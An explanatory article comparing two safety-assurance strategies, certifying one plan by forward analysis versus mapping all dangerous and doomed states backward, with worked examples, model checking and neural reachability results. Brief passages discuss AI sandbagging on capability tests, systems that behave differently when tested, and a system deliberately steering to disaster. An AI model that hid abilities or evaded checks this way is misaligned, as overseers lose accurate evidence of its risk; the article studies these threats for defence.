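# Proving one plan safe or mapping every dangerous state: two strategies of safety assurance

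## Two questions about the same system

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system will not cause serious harm. Engineers do it for nuclear reactors, aircraft and railway signals, and lately for software agents that use large language models to act on someone's behalf. Most methods take one of two approaches. An analyst can try to prove that one proposed way of running the system will not lead to harm, or can start from the harm and work out every situation and route that could lead to it.

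Proving one plan safe and mapping every dangerous state amount to the same job for some purposes. For others, they answer different questions, and a regulator or manager who needs one answer can easily accept the other in its place. A few terms from computer science and control engineering, and one very small example, make the difference exact.

### A system with seven states

A *state* is a model's full description of a system and its surroundings at one moment. Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020), in an informal tutorial from a robotics laboratory at the University of Toronto, give the example of a Rubik's cube, where each arrangement is a state and one can ask which arrangements are one, two or three moves away. A car's state would include its speed and steering angle as well as its position.

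An *unsafe state* is one in which the harm has already happened, such as a crash, an explosion or the theft of money. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in each state, and a *plan* is a policy for one task from one starting point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check what AI agents intend to do, treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions. It defines verification as determining whether that sequence satisfies a stated safety property.

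An example system has seven states and two actions, *a* and *b*. It starts in S. G is the goal, and X is the disaster, the only unsafe state. Both are final, so the system never leaves them.

| State | Action *a* leads to | Action *b* leads to |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | A | B |
| A | G | C |
| B | G | D |
| C | A | X |
| D | X | X |
| G (goal) | final | final |
| X (disaster) | final | final |

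Each action in this system has exactly one result. Few real systems work this way, but the important distinctions already appear in this one.

### Following one plan forward

Suppose someone submits a *candidate plan*, "*a*, then *a*", for approval. The natural way to check it is *forward analysis*, which computes every state that can follow from the starting states and checks that none of them is unsafe (Mitchell, 2007, *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*).

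Action *a* leads from S to A and then from A to G, where the run ends. The plan visits S, A and G, none of which is X, so the check ends after three states without examining B, C or D.

The analyst now has a *certificate*, meaning a proof or other checkable evidence that one policy is safe under stated assumptions. Anyone can check it by reading two rows of the table.

That economy matters more as systems grow. *Model checking* is the standard automated form of this kind of analysis. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis explain how it works in *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture. A program takes a model of a hardware or software design and a precise statement of what the design must do, then searches the model's states to determine whether the statement holds. If it doesn't, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run of the system that shows how the failure occurs. Clarke remarks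 that some people use model checking just for this feature.

The difficulty is the number of states. A counter with *n* bits has 2ⁿ states, so twenty bits give slightly more than a million. Emerson considers listing the states one by one adequate up to roughly that size. Clarke describes the effort to get past this limit as a 28-year quest. If a plan keeps the system on a narrow path through a huge graph, the analyst can avoid much of this work by ignoring the states off the path.

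### Working back from the disaster

*Backward analysis* starts from the unsafe states and computes every state that can, or must, lead to them. The choice between "can" and "must" greatly affects the result.

In the "can" sense, a *dangerous state* is one from which at least one possible course of action leads to an unsafe state. X is itself unsafe, so it is the first state on the list. The search then works backward along the arrows. It adds C, which has one arrow into X (action *b*), and D, which has two. Next it adds A and B, which each lead to C or D through action *b*, and then S, which leads to A and B. Another round finds no new states, so the search stops. *Revisiting Assumptions Ordering in CAR-Based Model Checking* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same stopping rule for backward search in general: when a further step back produces only states already on the list, the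 list is complete.

Six of the seven states are therefore dangerous. Only G escapes.

The "must" question concerns *doomed states*, from which every possible course of action leads to an unsafe state. The search again starts from X, but it now adds a state only when both of its actions lead to states already on the list. D qualifies. C does not, because action *a* leads back to A, and B does not, because action *a* leads to G. No other state qualifies after D is added, so the search ends with only D and X doomed. The other five states, S, A, B, C and G, make up the *safe region*, the set of all states that are not doomed and from which some way of staying safe still exists.

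A system can stay safe without ever reaching its goal. If it takes *b* at A and *a* at C, it will move between those two states forever, reaching neither the disaster nor the goal. The definition of the safe region allows this.

Several fields draw this distinction under their own names. In the logic that Emerson describes, one formula means that an event happens in some possible future, and another that it happens in all of them. If the event is arrival at X, the first formula holds in exactly the dangerous states and the second in exactly the doomed ones. Mitchell asks the strict question, "What states are doomed to become unsafe?", in the slides *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation* (2007). In robot planning, the doomed states are called the region of inevitable collision, as in the passage of that title in Steven LaValle's textbook. Researchers who train systems by trial and error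 speak of irrecoverable states, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), while *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses "viable" for a state from which some policy stays safe indefinitely. In these two papers and in LaValle's passage, a state is doomed when no choice of actions can keep the system safe.

Kuwajerwala and Chen ask how many states before a crash should count as unsafe. In the small graph, the unsafe states extend back to the start under the looser definition, but only one step back from the crash under the stricter one.

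The looser map is correct, but nobody could run a system by it. A rule that forbids dangerous states is already broken at S, and a rule that forbids only entering new ones permits no action there, since A and B are both dangerous. The map also puts A, which is one step from the goal, in the same class as D, where no action can help any more. Most useful systems would have the same problem under such a rule. For example, anyone who can drive a car can also crash it. The looser map's one excellent use is to check whether safety depends on the choice of policy. If S were not on the map, no behaviour could take the system from S to X, so every policy starting from S would be safe.

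The stricter map yields a usable list of forbidden actions: *b* at B and *b* at C. Of the eight choices open to a system in S, A, B or C, only these two leave the safe region, so the other six are allowed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates a classical result that the most permissive safe strategy of this kind, where one exists, is unique and depends only on the current state, and that the work of computing it grows with the number of states times the number of actions. Engineers use the term *shield* for a component that enforces such a list while the system runs.

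From here on, a *map* means the result of a backward analysis, which classifies every state by whether it can, or must, end in harm.

### One policy, or all of them

The certificate for "*a*, then *a*" proves only that this policy never reaches X from S. The map shows, for every state, whether any policy could still avoid X, and an analyst can use it to work out whether each policy is safe.

In the small graph, a policy that depends only on the current state must pick *a* or *b* in each of five states (G and X offer no choice), so there are 32 such policies. Eight of them take *a* at both S and A. The certificate covers all eight because they differ only in what they would do in states they never visit. It establishes nothing about the other 24.

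The map classifies all 32 policies as safe or unsafe. A policy that starts in S reaches X exactly when it reaches one of the two forbidden choices and takes it. Eight policies do this by taking *b* at S and *b* at B, and four more by taking *a* at S, *b* at A and *b* at C. That leaves 20 safe policies and 12 unsafe ones. Half of the 24 policies outside the certificate are unsafe, and the certificate does not show which. If the running system takes *b* at A by mistake, it enters C, a state the proof does not cover.

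An asymmetry in the other direction is easier to overlook. If the map shows that S lies in the safe region, a safe way forward exists, but that is no evidence that the system will take it. Judging whether it will also requires knowing something about the policy.

The difference is clearest when a proof fails. Forward analysis follows the candidate "*b*, then *b*" from S to B to D, where every action leads to X. This path is a counterexample that proves the candidate unsafe. It does not show that no safe plan exists, or even that the first step was a mistake, since "*b*, then *a*" reaches the goal. To prove that no safe plan exists, an analyst has to show that the starting state is doomed, which requires a statement about every policy. A proof can also fail for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as the software running out of time.

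*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that depends on this point. AI agents in the system handle requests, such as changes to an airline booking, by calling software tools. The agent writes its plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and an automated verifier checks the plan against a formal version of the company's rules before the agent calls any tool.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, computes how long ago the customer made it, and cancels it if the answer is 24 hours or less. The verifier rejects the plan because it omits a required step, confirming that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. Adding that check would fix the plan, so the verifier returns it to the planner with a diagnosis. The planner repairs the plan and resubmits it, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the attempts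 run out, the system falls back on the best partly verified plan and relies on checks during execution, without concluding that the reservation is impossible to cancel safely.

Both strategies depend on the same model and the same list of unsafe states. If the analyst leaves a harm off the list, the forward check will pass a plan that leads straight to it, and the backward search will never start from it. This is a real risk when software writes the list. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

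### Arguments, attacks and tests

For most systems that people have to approve, nobody has a complete graph, and the evidence is less rigorous. Three kinds of this evidence matter most for advanced AI, and each mainly helps answer one of the two questions.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. The paper quotes a definition that ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case is therefore closer to the certificate, since it covers one system and one use, under a stated set of assumptions. Those assumptions are harder to specify for AI than for a reactor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the traditional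 practice relies on clear system boundaries and known failure modes, while an AI system's behaviour varies with its prompts and its risks shift with later training.

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. It starts from a harm and looks for a way to reach it, so it is closer to the backward question. However, it finds individual routes, while a map would show all of them. A red team that finds the path from S through B and D to X has proved that S is dangerous, but it may have missed the path through A and C. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors, reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently elicit harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems, but that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

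A *capability evaluation* tests what a system can do rather than what it tends to do. It too is closer to the backward question, because its result applies to every policy. Suppose a test showed that the system in the small graph cannot perform action *b*. Every *b* arrow would disappear, leaving only the route from S through A to G. S would then no longer be a dangerous state, whatever the system tended to do.

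The argument depends on the test being accurate, and a system that can perform *b* may not do so when tested. Casper and Mindermann give priority to research on evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities (*sandbagging*). If an arrow were erased because a system hid its ability during a test, that arrow would still exist when the system was in use.

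## What proofs can establish in each direction

If its model is right, a complete model checker will find any route to harm, including those a capability test may miss. The model contains every transition, so a search in either direction can end with a definite answer.

### Two searches and when they stop

Let I be the set of starting states and U the set of unsafe states. Dong and colleagues set out the forward and backward searches as mirror images of each other:

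| | Forward search | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| First set | F₀ = I | B₀ = U |
| Each further set | Fᵢ₊₁ = all states that can follow a state in Fᵢ | Bᵢ₊₁ = all states that can precede a state in Bᵢ |
| Stop with "unsafe" | Fᵢ contains an unsafe state | Bᵢ contains a starting state |
| Stop with "safe" | Fᵢ₊₁ adds nothing to the earlier sets | Bᵢ₊₁ adds nothing to the earlier sets |

When a search returns "unsafe", it can use its sets to recover a counterexample, which is a finite path. A forward search takes the unsafe state it found, picks a predecessor from the previous set, and repeats this until it reaches the start. In the seven-state system, with both actions allowed, each search finds such a path after three steps.

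If the number of states is finite, one of the two stops must eventually occur. If it is infinite, the direction of the search can determine whether it ends. For example, suppose a counter holds whole numbers from 0 upward, starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and must never show 7. The forward search lists 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on without end. The backward search lists 7, 5, 3 and 1, finds that nothing comes before 1, and stops with a proof of safety. If the counter instead starts at 3 and counts down by 1 to 0, with 5 as the unsafe value, the forward search finishes after four states, but the backward search lists 5, 6, 7, 8 and so on without end.

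Industrial tools combine the two directions. Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples of limited length, so it finds shallow bugs quickly but cannot prove that the system has no bugs. Complementary approximate reachability, the method that Dong and colleagues improve, builds up a set of states that the system can definitely reach from the start, while trimming a set that includes every state from which the system could reach U. Expanding the first set can reveal a counterexample, and trimming the second can produce a proof of safety. Each method solves some problems that the others cannot solve with the same time and hardware, so engineers often keep several.

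### Proving safety without listing states

The even-number counter has an easier proof than either search. Its value is always even, and 7 is odd. "The value is even" is an *inductive invariant*, a property that meets three conditions:

- It holds in every starting state.
- Whenever it holds in a state, it also holds in every state that can follow.
- It fails in every unsafe state.

By induction, the first two conditions guarantee that the property always holds, and the third then rules out harm. An analyst can check all three with a line of arithmetic, even though the counter can take infinitely many values.

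A property can hold at every step without being inductive. "The value is not 7" holds throughout this counter's run, but it fails the second condition because the rule takes 5 to 7. The counter never reaches 5, and the invariant must be strong enough to include that fact.

The smallest invariant is the set of states that a complete forward search would collect, and the largest one that excludes U is the set that a complete backward search would leave out. For the counter, the smallest is the even numbers and the largest is every number except 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every invariant that proves safety lies between these two, inclusive, and the analyst can use whichever of them is easiest to describe.

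Finding an invariant is the hard part. For systems that move continuously, it is usually a function that gives each state a number, together with a proof that this number never crosses a certain level as the system runs. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues note in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that such functions are often difficult to construct in practice. Linear systems are an exception, and *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) points to an efficient way to compute invariant sets even for those with many variables.

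The scope of the proof depends on which transitions the model includes. If the model includes only the transitions a candidate plan would take, the invariant proves that plan safe. If it includes every action available to the system, the same three checks prove every policy safe.

### The order of the choices

Physical systems usually have inputs, which affect the system's behavior but are not determined by its state. For an aircraft, these include gusts of wind and the pilot's movements of the stick. An analyst should assume the worst about the wind, but may assume that the pilot will choose well. Mitchell shows that this difference determines which direction of analysis gives a correct answer.

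The comparison covers eight constructs, which come from three either-or choices. The first is whether to work forward from I or backward from U. The second is between a *reach set*, which contains the states that the system can occupy at exactly one time, and a *reach tube*, which contains those it can occupy at any time up to a limit. The third concerns the input. *Maximal* constructs use it to make the set as large as possible, while *minimal* ones keep only the states that fit every input. For tubes, this gives four definitions:

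- The maximal forward tube contains a state if **some** input takes **some** starting state there.
- The minimal forward tube contains a state if, for **every** input, **some** starting state ends up there.
- The maximal backward tube contains a state if **some** input leads from it to **some** unsafe state.
- The minimal backward tube contains a state if **every** input leads from it to **some** unsafe state.

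Up to the time limit, the maximal backward tube contains exactly the dangerous states, and the minimal backward tube contains exactly the doomed ones.

Mitchell proves that either direction works when the input is worst-case. The system is safe against every input exactly when the maximal forward tube does not intersect U, and also exactly when the maximal backward tube does not intersect I. The reachable sets give the same answer as the tubes if the analyst checks them at every time. Every quantifier in these conditions is "there exists", so their order makes no difference. A harmful run starts in I and ends in U, and an analyst can find it by searching from either end.

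Only the minimal backward tube always correctly determines whether a safe input exists. Every starting state has a safe input exactly when this tube does not intersect I. The input may differ from one starting state to another, as a policy's choice would.

The minimal backward *sets* can miss states from which danger is unavoidable, even if the analyst checks every moment. In the longer version of the paper, Mitchell gives a one-dimensional example. An object drifts left at a speed that the input can set anywhere between 1 and 3, and the unsafe zone runs from −1 to 0. An object that starts at position 1 must cross the zone. At speed 3 it is inside from time 1/3 to time 2/3, but at speed 1 it does not enter until time 1. Since there is no single moment at which it must be inside, its starting position belongs to none of the sets, although it belongs to the tube.

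The minimal forward tube fails more completely, since Mitchell proves that it gives no information about whether a safe input exists. Its definition fixes the point in U first, then the input, then the starting state. If the tube misses U, each unsafe point has some input that avoids it, but that input may steer the system into a different unsafe point. If the tube touches U at some point, every input leads some starting state to that point, but each of those starting states might be safe under another input.

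### An obstacle three units ahead

Mitchell's main example can be worked by hand. A system moves right at speed 1, and the input sets its vertical speed anywhere between −1 and 1. The system starts in a rectangular zone, and an obstacle stands 3 units to the right of the zone. The zone and the obstacle are centred on the same horizontal line.

The worst place to start is on the centre line at the front edge. From there the system reaches the obstacle in 3 units of time, so it can climb or descend by at most 3 units first. It can therefore avoid an obstacle that extends 2 units above and below the line, but not one that extends 4.

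The minimal backward tube gives this result for every starting point at once. It consists of the obstacle and a triangle whose base is the obstacle's front face. The triangle's tip lies on the centre line, and its distance in front of the face equals the obstacle's half-height. With a half-height of 2, the tip is 1 unit short of the starting zone. With a half-height of 4, the tip is 1 unit inside the zone, and the part of the triangle within the zone contains exactly the starting points from which a collision is unavoidable.

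The minimal forward tube also ends in a triangle, which points away from the starting zone. A point straight ahead at distance *d* is in the triangle only if the system could reach it both by climbing all the way and by descending all the way, which requires one starting point *d* lower and another *d* higher. The triangle's length therefore equals half the height of the starting zone and doesn't depend on the size of the obstacle. The tube touches the obstacle whenever the starting zone is tall enough, whether or not the system can avoid it.

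| Half-height of starting zone | Half-height of obstacle | Avoidable from every start? | Backward tube touches starting zone? | Forward tube touches obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes (false alarm) |
| 2 | 4 | No | Yes | No (missed danger) |
| 4 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Checking a candidate plan forward is still sound, because a plan removes the free choice. Suppose the plan is to climb at full speed from the upper half of the zone and descend at full speed from the lower half. Each starting point then has exactly one future. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *BURNS*, call a system with a fixed policy of this kind autonomous. The analyst should treat any remaining inputs, such as wind, as worst-case anyway, so either direction can answer whether the plan is safe. The forward check passes this plan for the smaller obstacle.

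The simpler plan "always climb" fails for the same obstacle if the zone's half-height is 2, although the first plan is safe. Starting from the lowest point of the front edge, at height −2, the system hits the obstacle at height 1.

In many real problems, a disturbance such as a gust of wind affects the system along with the controller. Control engineers then define the backward tube as the states from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance leads to failure. Mitchell warns that the result depends on what information each has about the other's action. A controller that can respond to a gust can avoid failure from more states than one that must commit beforehand.

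### When the sets are only approximate

Sidrane and Tumova explain that computing these sets exactly is usually intractable for anything more complex than a linear system. Analysts therefore compute an *over-approximation*, which contains the true set and possibly more, or an *under-approximation*, which contains only part of it.

Proving safety requires an over-approximation, whether the analysis runs forward or backward. If the enlarged set of future states contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because they may all lie in the added part. An under-approximation of the backward set cannot prove safety, since it may leave out a state that leads to harm. When computed backward from a goal, it is useful for proving that a system will get there, because every state in it leads to the goal.

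Mitchell's equivalence between the two directions holds for exact sets, but with approximate sets one direction can succeed where the other fails. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case in a simulated robot controlled by a neural network.

The network had learned to steer the robot around an obstacle. The robot passed above the obstacle when it started above the centre line, and below the obstacle when it started below the line. Every run was safe, but the forward method enclosed all possible positions at each step in a single convex shape, which has no gaps or hollows. Once the runs divided, any convex shape that contained both groups also contained the space between them, where the obstacle stood. The forward check, which took 0.5 seconds, therefore could not certify the robot. When the researchers moved the starting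 zone so that every run passed above the obstacle, the same method succeeded.

The backward method took 2.0 seconds and certified the original case. It started from the obstacle. Because the controller steers away from the obstacle, only nearby states led into it, and the backward sets never came near the starting zone. In principle, a forward analyst could split the starting zone into an upper and a lower part, but the split would have to follow the exact line where the network's decision changes. Rober and colleagues expect that to be difficult in practice.

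### Running a neural network backward

A neural network is hard to run in reverse. One of its most common operations replaces every negative number with zero, so an output of zero could have come from infinitely many inputs. The matrices that connect its layers also often have no inverse. Rober and colleagues avoid reversing the network by first finding every state from which *some* permitted control could reach the target in one step, which requires no knowledge of the network. They then use standard forward tools to bound what the network would do in that region, and discard the states from which it could not reach the target.

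The result is a backward analysis of one policy. It covers states that the planned run never visits, but it assumes this controller in every state. Working backward from harm produces a map that holds for other policies only if the analyst leaves the control free.

Even for a single policy, the backward sets can reveal faults that a safety verdict does not. In another version of the robot, the network chose a speed and a heading between 0 and 2π. The backward sets did not overlap the starting zone to the left of the obstacle, so the robot was safe from there. But they extended to the right of the obstacle, which the researchers had not expected.

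The fault came from numbering headings from 0 to 2π. On the right of the obstacle, the correct heading is close to 0 just above the centre line and close to 2π just below it, and both mean "go right". The network's output has to change continuously, so somewhere between those two positions it must be π, which means "go left", into the obstacle. If the designers had numbered headings from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared on the left and made the starting zone unsafe.

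Forward and backward analysis can also be combined. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), the analyst divides a run into a longer forward part and a shorter backward part. The forward part computes the set of states the system can be in at each step and checks that none of them is unsafe. The backward part computes which states could lead to an unsafe one in the remaining steps. If the last forward set contains none of these states, the whole run is safe. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the analyst must show that the last forward set lies inside an under-approximation of the states that are certain to get there.

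Akinwande and colleagues tested the strategy on an actuated cart, a simplified car and the attitude control of an aircraft. These are the times in seconds for the largest controllers:

| System | Variables in the state | Forward only, both properties | Combined, avoiding harm | Combined, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Car | 4 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

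The combined method proved the car safe about seven times faster than forward analysis alone. This slightly overstates its advantage, because one forward run checks both properties, while the combined method needs a separate run for each. For both properties together, it was about 3.7 times faster on this car controller and about half as fast on the aircraft. On the cart it only added work. The backward part takes so much computation that the researchers gave it at most a quarter of the steps, and only 3 of 50 for the car.

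Its over-approximations were much tighter than earlier ones. For the aircraft, its backward sets had less than 1/2,900 the volume of those from the previous best method, which often ran out of time. Smaller sets mean fewer false alarms, but a system with six variables is still small.

### The price of each further variable

In 2007, Mitchell reported that forward methods that follow a moving set of states had handled systems with hundreds of variables, but nobody had shown that backward methods scaled much beyond four. The backward methods usually worked on a fixed grid covering the whole state space.

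The gap in how many variables the two strategies can handle comes mostly from the use of grids. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact answer to a three-variable aircraft problem on a grid with 81 points along each axis, or about 531,000 points. An equally fine grid in nine variables would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ points. For many methods that follow a moving set, the computation needed grows only as a power of the number of variables, according to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*.

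Mitchell found a second problem with working backward, which more computing power doesn't remove. In many well-designed systems, runs that start close together get closer over time. Two rooms with the same thermostat, for example, may start a few degrees apart and end up at almost the same temperature. Small calculation errors therefore shrink when the analyst works forward but grow when the analyst works backward, because a tiny difference in the final temperature corresponds to a large one at the start.

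Mitchell's example is a toggle circuit, whose output should switch at half the rate of its input. Forward analysis had already verified the circuit, but in a backward analysis, an error could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³⁴) or more over one short simulation. If a system can run in reverse, a forward algorithm can compute a backward set by following the reversed motion, but the errors grow just as much because their growth depends on which set the analyst computes rather than on the algorithm.

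### Backward maps that a network learns

Researchers now compute backward tubes for far larger systems by training a neural network to replace the grid. The network learns a *value function*, which gives each state the smallest safety margin that would occur on a run from there, with the controller playing its best and the disturbance its worst. If ℓ(x) is the margin in state x, and f gives the next state after control u and disturbance d, then the value at step k is

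V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k+1) ).

At the last step, V equals ℓ. The backward tube is the set of states where V is zero or less. The formula doesn't depend on a particular policy, so the result maps every dangerous state.

The network satisfies such an equation only approximately, and the direction of its errors matters. DeepReach, an earlier method, penalises errors in both directions equally, so it can give an unsafe state a positive value, which marks it as safe. Givens and colleagues train their network to err towards caution. On a six-variable pursuit between two aircraft, DeepReach misclassified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while the new method misclassified 0.06 per cent. The share of safe states misclassified as unsafe rose from 0.32 to 0.65 per cent.

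A map that misses no dangerous state can still be useless for steering. When the researchers removed the part of the training that keeps the tube from growing too large, the network classified every state as unsafe. In three-variable trials, aircraft whose controllers relied on this map collided in 35 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for aircraft that ignored it and flew straight.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe. The proof doesn't extend to the trained network, which only approximates that solution. To extend it, they would need a bound on the network's error that holds in every state. They instead estimate a bound from 200,000 random samples, which supports 99.9 per cent confidence that it holds across 99 per cent of the sampled space. For their largest systems, with nine and thirteen variables,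 no exact solution exists for comparison.

Some learned certificates have a formal proof. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure in which a verifier checks the network and returns counterexamples for further training. According to the paper, these counterexamples are sparse and correct the network only locally. The procedure begins with neural models, learned from sampled data, of the system under its existing controller, so the result also depends on the quality of those models.

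The largest system in these studies has 80 variables. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, chose a system that breaks down into simple parts so that they could calculate the true answer. The task was to reach a target, and their network wrongly predicted success in 2.1 per cent of the states from which the system would fail. For a thirteen-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, the network classified 3.7 per cent of the state space as safe, and a statistical check certified nearly all of that. The share is small partly because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most randomly chosen states. The network was also too cautious, rejecting about a fifth of the states from which its own controller succeeded.

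"Certified" here means that, with near certainty, at most 1 per cent of runs from the region break the safety rule. In another test, two cars had to pass each other where a stranded vehicle narrowed the road. Every starting state in the main region was safe by construction, yet the learned controller failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. The check still certified the whole region, because the definition allows up to 1,000 failures.

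## When the system departs from the certified plan

Even an exact certificate covers only the policy the analyst examined, and the running system may do something else. A *deviation* is any behaviour, accidental or deliberate, that differs from the certified policy. A controller may occasionally issue the wrong command, an operator may press keys in an order missing from the model, or the system may be pursuing an aim of its own. These cases need different evidence, and the seven-state system is small enough to quantify the difference.

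### Random slips

The certified plan takes *a* at S and *a* at A. Suppose the system has a 1 per cent chance of taking the other action at every step. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) deals with such errors, where the agent gives the wrong instruction. It distinguishes them from errors where the instruction is right but the environment carries it out differently.

The plan never visits B or C, so it contains no instruction for either. Suppose the designers add a recovery rule that takes *a* in both. Let *p* = 0.01 be the slip rate, and for each state *s*, let x(*s*) be the probability that a run from *s* ends in X.

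- At B, the rule leads to G and a slip leads to D, which is doomed. So x(B) = p = 0.01.
- At C, the rule leads back to A and a slip leads to X. So x(C) = (1 − p) · x(A) + p.
- At A, the plan leads to G and a slip leads to C. So x(A) = p · x(C).

The equations for A and C together give x(A) = p² / (1 − p + p²), or about 0.000101. A run from S goes to A with probability 0.99 and to B with probability 0.01, so

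x(S) = 0.99 × 0.000101 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002.

The chance of disaster is 0.02 per cent, or one run in 5,000. Every route to X now needs at least two slips, so the risk is about 2p², where p is the slip rate. Halving the slip rate therefore cuts the risk to a quarter.

Without the recovery rule, the result depends on what the system does off the plan. Suppose it picks *a* or *b* with equal probability at B and C, and follows the plan again if it gets back to A. Then x(B) = 0.5 and x(C) = 0.5 · x(A) + 0.5, which makes x(A) about 0.00503. From S, the risk is 0.99 × 0.00503 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 1 per cent. This is roughly *p* because a single slip, at S or A, now raises the risk to about one half.

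| Behaviour at B and C | Chance of disaster from B | Chance of disaster from S |
|---|---|---|
| Takes *a*, with 1% slips | 1% | 0.02% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 1.0% |
| Takes *b*, with 1% slips | 99% | 2.0% |

The certificate is equally valid for all three systems, but the risk of disaster per run varies by a factor of about a hundred. Over a thousand runs, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent with the recovery rule and more than 99.99 per cent with random choices.

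The low figure also assumes that slips are independent. If the cause of one slip, such as a failing sensor, raises the chance of another to 50 per cent until the system is back on the plan, the equations are the same as those for the random chooser, and the risk is 1 per cent despite the recovery rule.

An analyst who counts slips doesn't need their probabilities. The plan with its recovery rule survives any single slip, but no policy can survive every pair of slips. Proving that the plan survives any single slip requires only a slightly larger certificate, one that covers the recovery rule from B and C as well as the plan from S. That may well be enough for a system whose only fault is an occasional slip.

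### Conditions outside the model

A slip follows a transition already in the model, but the real environment may also add transitions that the model lacks. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2021) defines a controller's tolerance as the changes to the environment under which the controller still guarantees the required property. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) treats a change as a set of extra transitions and computes all the largest sets that a controller can tolerate.

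The answer has to consist of sets of changes because changes that are harmless on their own can be fatal in combination. Under the policy that chooses *a* everywhere, it is harmless if *a* at S sometimes leads to B, because *a* at B leads to G. It is also harmless if *a* at B sometimes leads to D, as long as the system never visits B. With both changes, the system can go from S through B and D to X.

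The method's most informative test is on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. In the expected routine, a nurse types a letter to choose X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires the beam. The safety requirement is that a component called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. Ordinary model checking shows that both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, meet this requirement if the nurse follows the routine.

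An operator might select electron mode, go back with the "up" key and switch to X-ray mode. On the Therac-20, hardware interlocks prevent the beam from firing until the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-25 had no such interlocks, so a fast operator could fire an X-ray beam too early. This fault caused real overdoses. Using their tool, Meira-Góes and colleagues found that the Therac-25 tolerates strictly less than the Therac-20. They then changed the modelled software to ignore all keystrokes from the "beam ready" message until the turntable carrying the flattener is in position, which made the two machines equally tolerant.

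The researchers built these models from published accounts of the accidents, so they knew which details mattered. But the tool did not need a list of operator errors, because it considered every possible extra transition between the modelled states. Comparing the results for the two machines pointed to the bug. The tool would still miss an error that leads to a state missing from the model. The computation can also grow exponentially with the size of the environment and controller models.

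For continuous systems, analysts usually account for unknown effects by adding a bounded disturbance. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) studies controllers that rely on a learned model of the world. It uses held-out data to estimate bounds on the model's error, then assumes the error always takes the most harmful value within those bounds. A forward analysis checks the controller from all starting states. If the controller fails this check, a backward analysis finds the starting states from which it is still safe. This can yield a valid certificate for a smaller set of starting states, provided the real errors stay within the estimated bounds.

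Many learned controllers are too complex for their tolerance to be calculated exactly. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to search for small changes in the system that make a controller break a requirement. Each change found sets an upper limit on the controller's tolerance. Because the search can miss such changes, finding none does not set a lower limit.

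### A system that pursues something else

Slip rates and error bounds describe accidental departures from the plan. A system that chooses *b* at S and again at B is certain to reach X in three steps, and its choices are linked because they serve the same goal.

Counting deviations does not reveal this. An observer who records only the first action of each run could not distinguish the following two systems. One has the recovery rule and a 1 per cent slip rate. The other follows the plan perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and heads for X in the remaining one. Both take *b* at S in 1 per cent of runs, but the second ends in disaster fifty times as often. The observed rate may also not carry over from testing to use, since some systems can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

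A cautious analyst assumes the worst about the system's own choices, as they would about the wind. The certificate then no longer provides assurance, because it depends on a policy that the system may abandon. Since S is a dangerous state, some sequence of actions leads from it to X, so safety now depends on making some actions unavailable to the system.

### Removing as few actions as possible

In the seven-state system, the actions to remove are *b* at B and *b* at C, the two that leave the safe region. Without them, the system can't reach X through a slip, a random choice or a policy aimed at X, so every policy has zero chance of disaster, though the system may still circle between A and C.

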